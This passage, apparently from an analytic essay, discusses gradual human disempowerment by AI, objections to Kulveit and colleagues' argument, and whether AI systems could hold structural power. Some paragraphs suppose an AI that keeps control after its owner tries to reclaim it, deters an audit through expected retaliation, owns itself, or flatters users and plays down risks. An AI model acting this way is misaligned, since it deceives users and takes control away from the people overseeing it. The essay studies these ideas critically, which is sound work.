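An old estimate can also be too high, as the housing ministry's exit from Palantir showed. The agency could update its own in four ways:

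- Once a year, ask every caseworker to decide 50 closed claims without the model.
- After each new version of the model, repeat the trial that compares decisions with and without it.
- Whenever a procedure changes, record which steps staff could no longer do by hand.
- Before each renewal, rehearse the exit again, and check what alternatives the agency and the supplier each have.

The yearly test is more useful for judging the office than for judging individuals. If a caseworker usually gets 80% of claims right, chance alone typically moves her score on a 50-claim test by about 6 points. The claims should also be equally hard each year, because an easier set could hide a loss of skill.

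### If institutions need people less

Caseworkers who understand the files also protect claimants, because they can object to an unfair instruction or refuse to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need gives institutions a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content.

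If AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to look after people. People also become less able to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike costs an employer nothing if it doesn't need the workers. This can happen if companies and governments just keep choosing the cheaper or faster option because their rivals do, even if no AI system disobeys anyone or seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention because it doesn't need their taxes. About 60% of American national income now goes to labour. A government that got most of its revenue from AI firms' profits could neglect schools without losing much revenue. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it wouldn't have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd.

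The usual remedies might only move the problem. If the state taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state for money while the state stopped depending on them. Firms could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might grow richer while losing their say over where society was going, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible and might even end in extinction.

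Much of this is a forecast, and the historical comparison supports only part of it. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, so they can't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody. Pensioners are an awkward case for the argument, because rich democracies spend heavily on them although most no longer work. But pensioners vote, and they have working children who expect pensions of their own. (The "potential" disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues counted in conversations with Claude concerns individual users' judgement, so it doesn't measure this process.)

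### Would everyone lose power, and for good?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the machines. Wages might vanish, but the income from AI would go to the owners of capital, who could have AI systems invest it for them. Most people might lose influence while a few owners and officials gained it. The notes express doubt that this small group could also lose power if its AI systems were well aligned and warned it truthfully of the danger. Their guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

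One reply is that ownership has value only to the extent that courts and police enforce it, so people living on investments would need the state's goodwill. Someone who loses her savings is much better off if she can still earn a wage. Formal authority can also outlast real control, as with the British monarch, who still appoints the prime minister. But the monarch lost power to other people, so this example fits the concentration or transfer of power better than a loss of power by all humans.

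The notes also give a stronger version of the argument, in which about twenty AI companies compete and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who want honest systems use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy, while everyone else adopts beliefs that justify handing more over to AI. The scenario is coherent and everyone loses in it, but it relies on AI systems being at least somewhat misaligned.

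Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. They describe feedback loops that only make matters worse, but societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI now displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries would also follow different paths, and the European Union might cushion job losses better than the United States.

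Resistance makes a smooth slide into dependence less likely, but it may fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work best while employers still need the strikers, so workers would have the most leverage early, when the danger is hardest to see.

According to the notes, early action may not be necessary because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. The agency's figures support both sides. Its exit cost doubled over five years, though no single year looked alarming, but a simple rule about training recruits would have prevented much of the increase. Waiting is reasonable only if somebody keeps measuring the problem and can still act on the results.

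A claim that disempowerment is permanent needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI, even on a large scale, permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining influence, such as the right to overrule a system, the ability to replace it and institutions that could change the arrangement. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* similarly argues that showing AI systems could seize vast power isn't enough to show that humans would be disempowered.

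Power can be concentrated without being permanent. Dictatorships and monopolies can last for decades and still end, often because their leaders quarrel or a rival appears. Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI might weaken some routes to recovery, for example by helping a state stop protests before they spread, but they don't show that every route would close. Their argument gives good reasons to watch for a loss of influence, but much weaker reasons to think the loss would be permanent.

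Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Neither figure would show whether institutions had stopped serving people. It would help to compare governments that came to rely less on taxes from wages with similar governments that didn't, and see whether the first group cut services or rights more. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much stronger if that group did and voters repeatedly tried and failed to reverse the cuts, and weaker if voters usually succeeded.

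### Could an AI system itself hold structural power?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It argues that these systems already screen job applicants, decide loans and choose what information people see, with little human involvement and with effects that nobody can fully trace to one person. It doesn't claim that the systems are conscious or deserve to count as persons. It also argues that laws that treat AI as a product or a platform often address its power only after the important design choices have taken effect.

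The comparison with companies is useful because we already say that companies have power without thinking they have feelings. But a company can own property, sign contracts and hold out for a better price, and the agency's model can't. If the model becomes hard to replace, the firm that supplies it collects the higher fee. Similarly, when Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer in June 2026, the models had no influence over the decision, however much customers needed them.

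People can depend heavily on something that has no power over them. Lorry drivers plan their routes around a low bridge, but only the bridge's owner could demand a toll. Even an AI system that passed Lazar's test for exercising power would have structural power only if it could use its position to change the terms others face.

Calling the system an actor also has a practical risk, because the manager who set a refusal threshold could then blame the model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could fairly answer that courts hold companies liable without excusing their directors, so recognising another actor needn't excuse anyone.

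The strongest evidence for their view would be a system that controlled money, computing or access, and kept that control after its owner tried to take it back. Their view would also gain support if people made concessions because of what they expected the system to do, whatever its owner wanted. For example, a ministry might drop an audit because it expected the system to stop processing payments if the audit went ahead, even though the supplier had agreed to it.

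If owners and deployers could still change the system and get the results they wanted, that would be evidence that power stays with them. At the agency, an investigator could ask the firm to restore an old threshold and see whether refusals return to their former level. She could also check who can sign contracts, spend the profits and shut the system down, and whether they have ever done so against the system's recommendations.

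The hardest case would be a system that its owner was entitled to switch off but couldn't do without. If the model firm's own engineers could no longer maintain the model without its help, everyone would depend on it, but it still might not be demanding anything. Guzzini would call the result governance, not power. That could change if the system acquired resources of its own. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might come to own themselves in effect. According to the notes on their paper, there is no competitive reason for this, because an owner could let an AI system make money unsupervised and still keep the profits. An investigator could test whether the owner still controls the profits by checking what happens when the owner tries to withdraw them.
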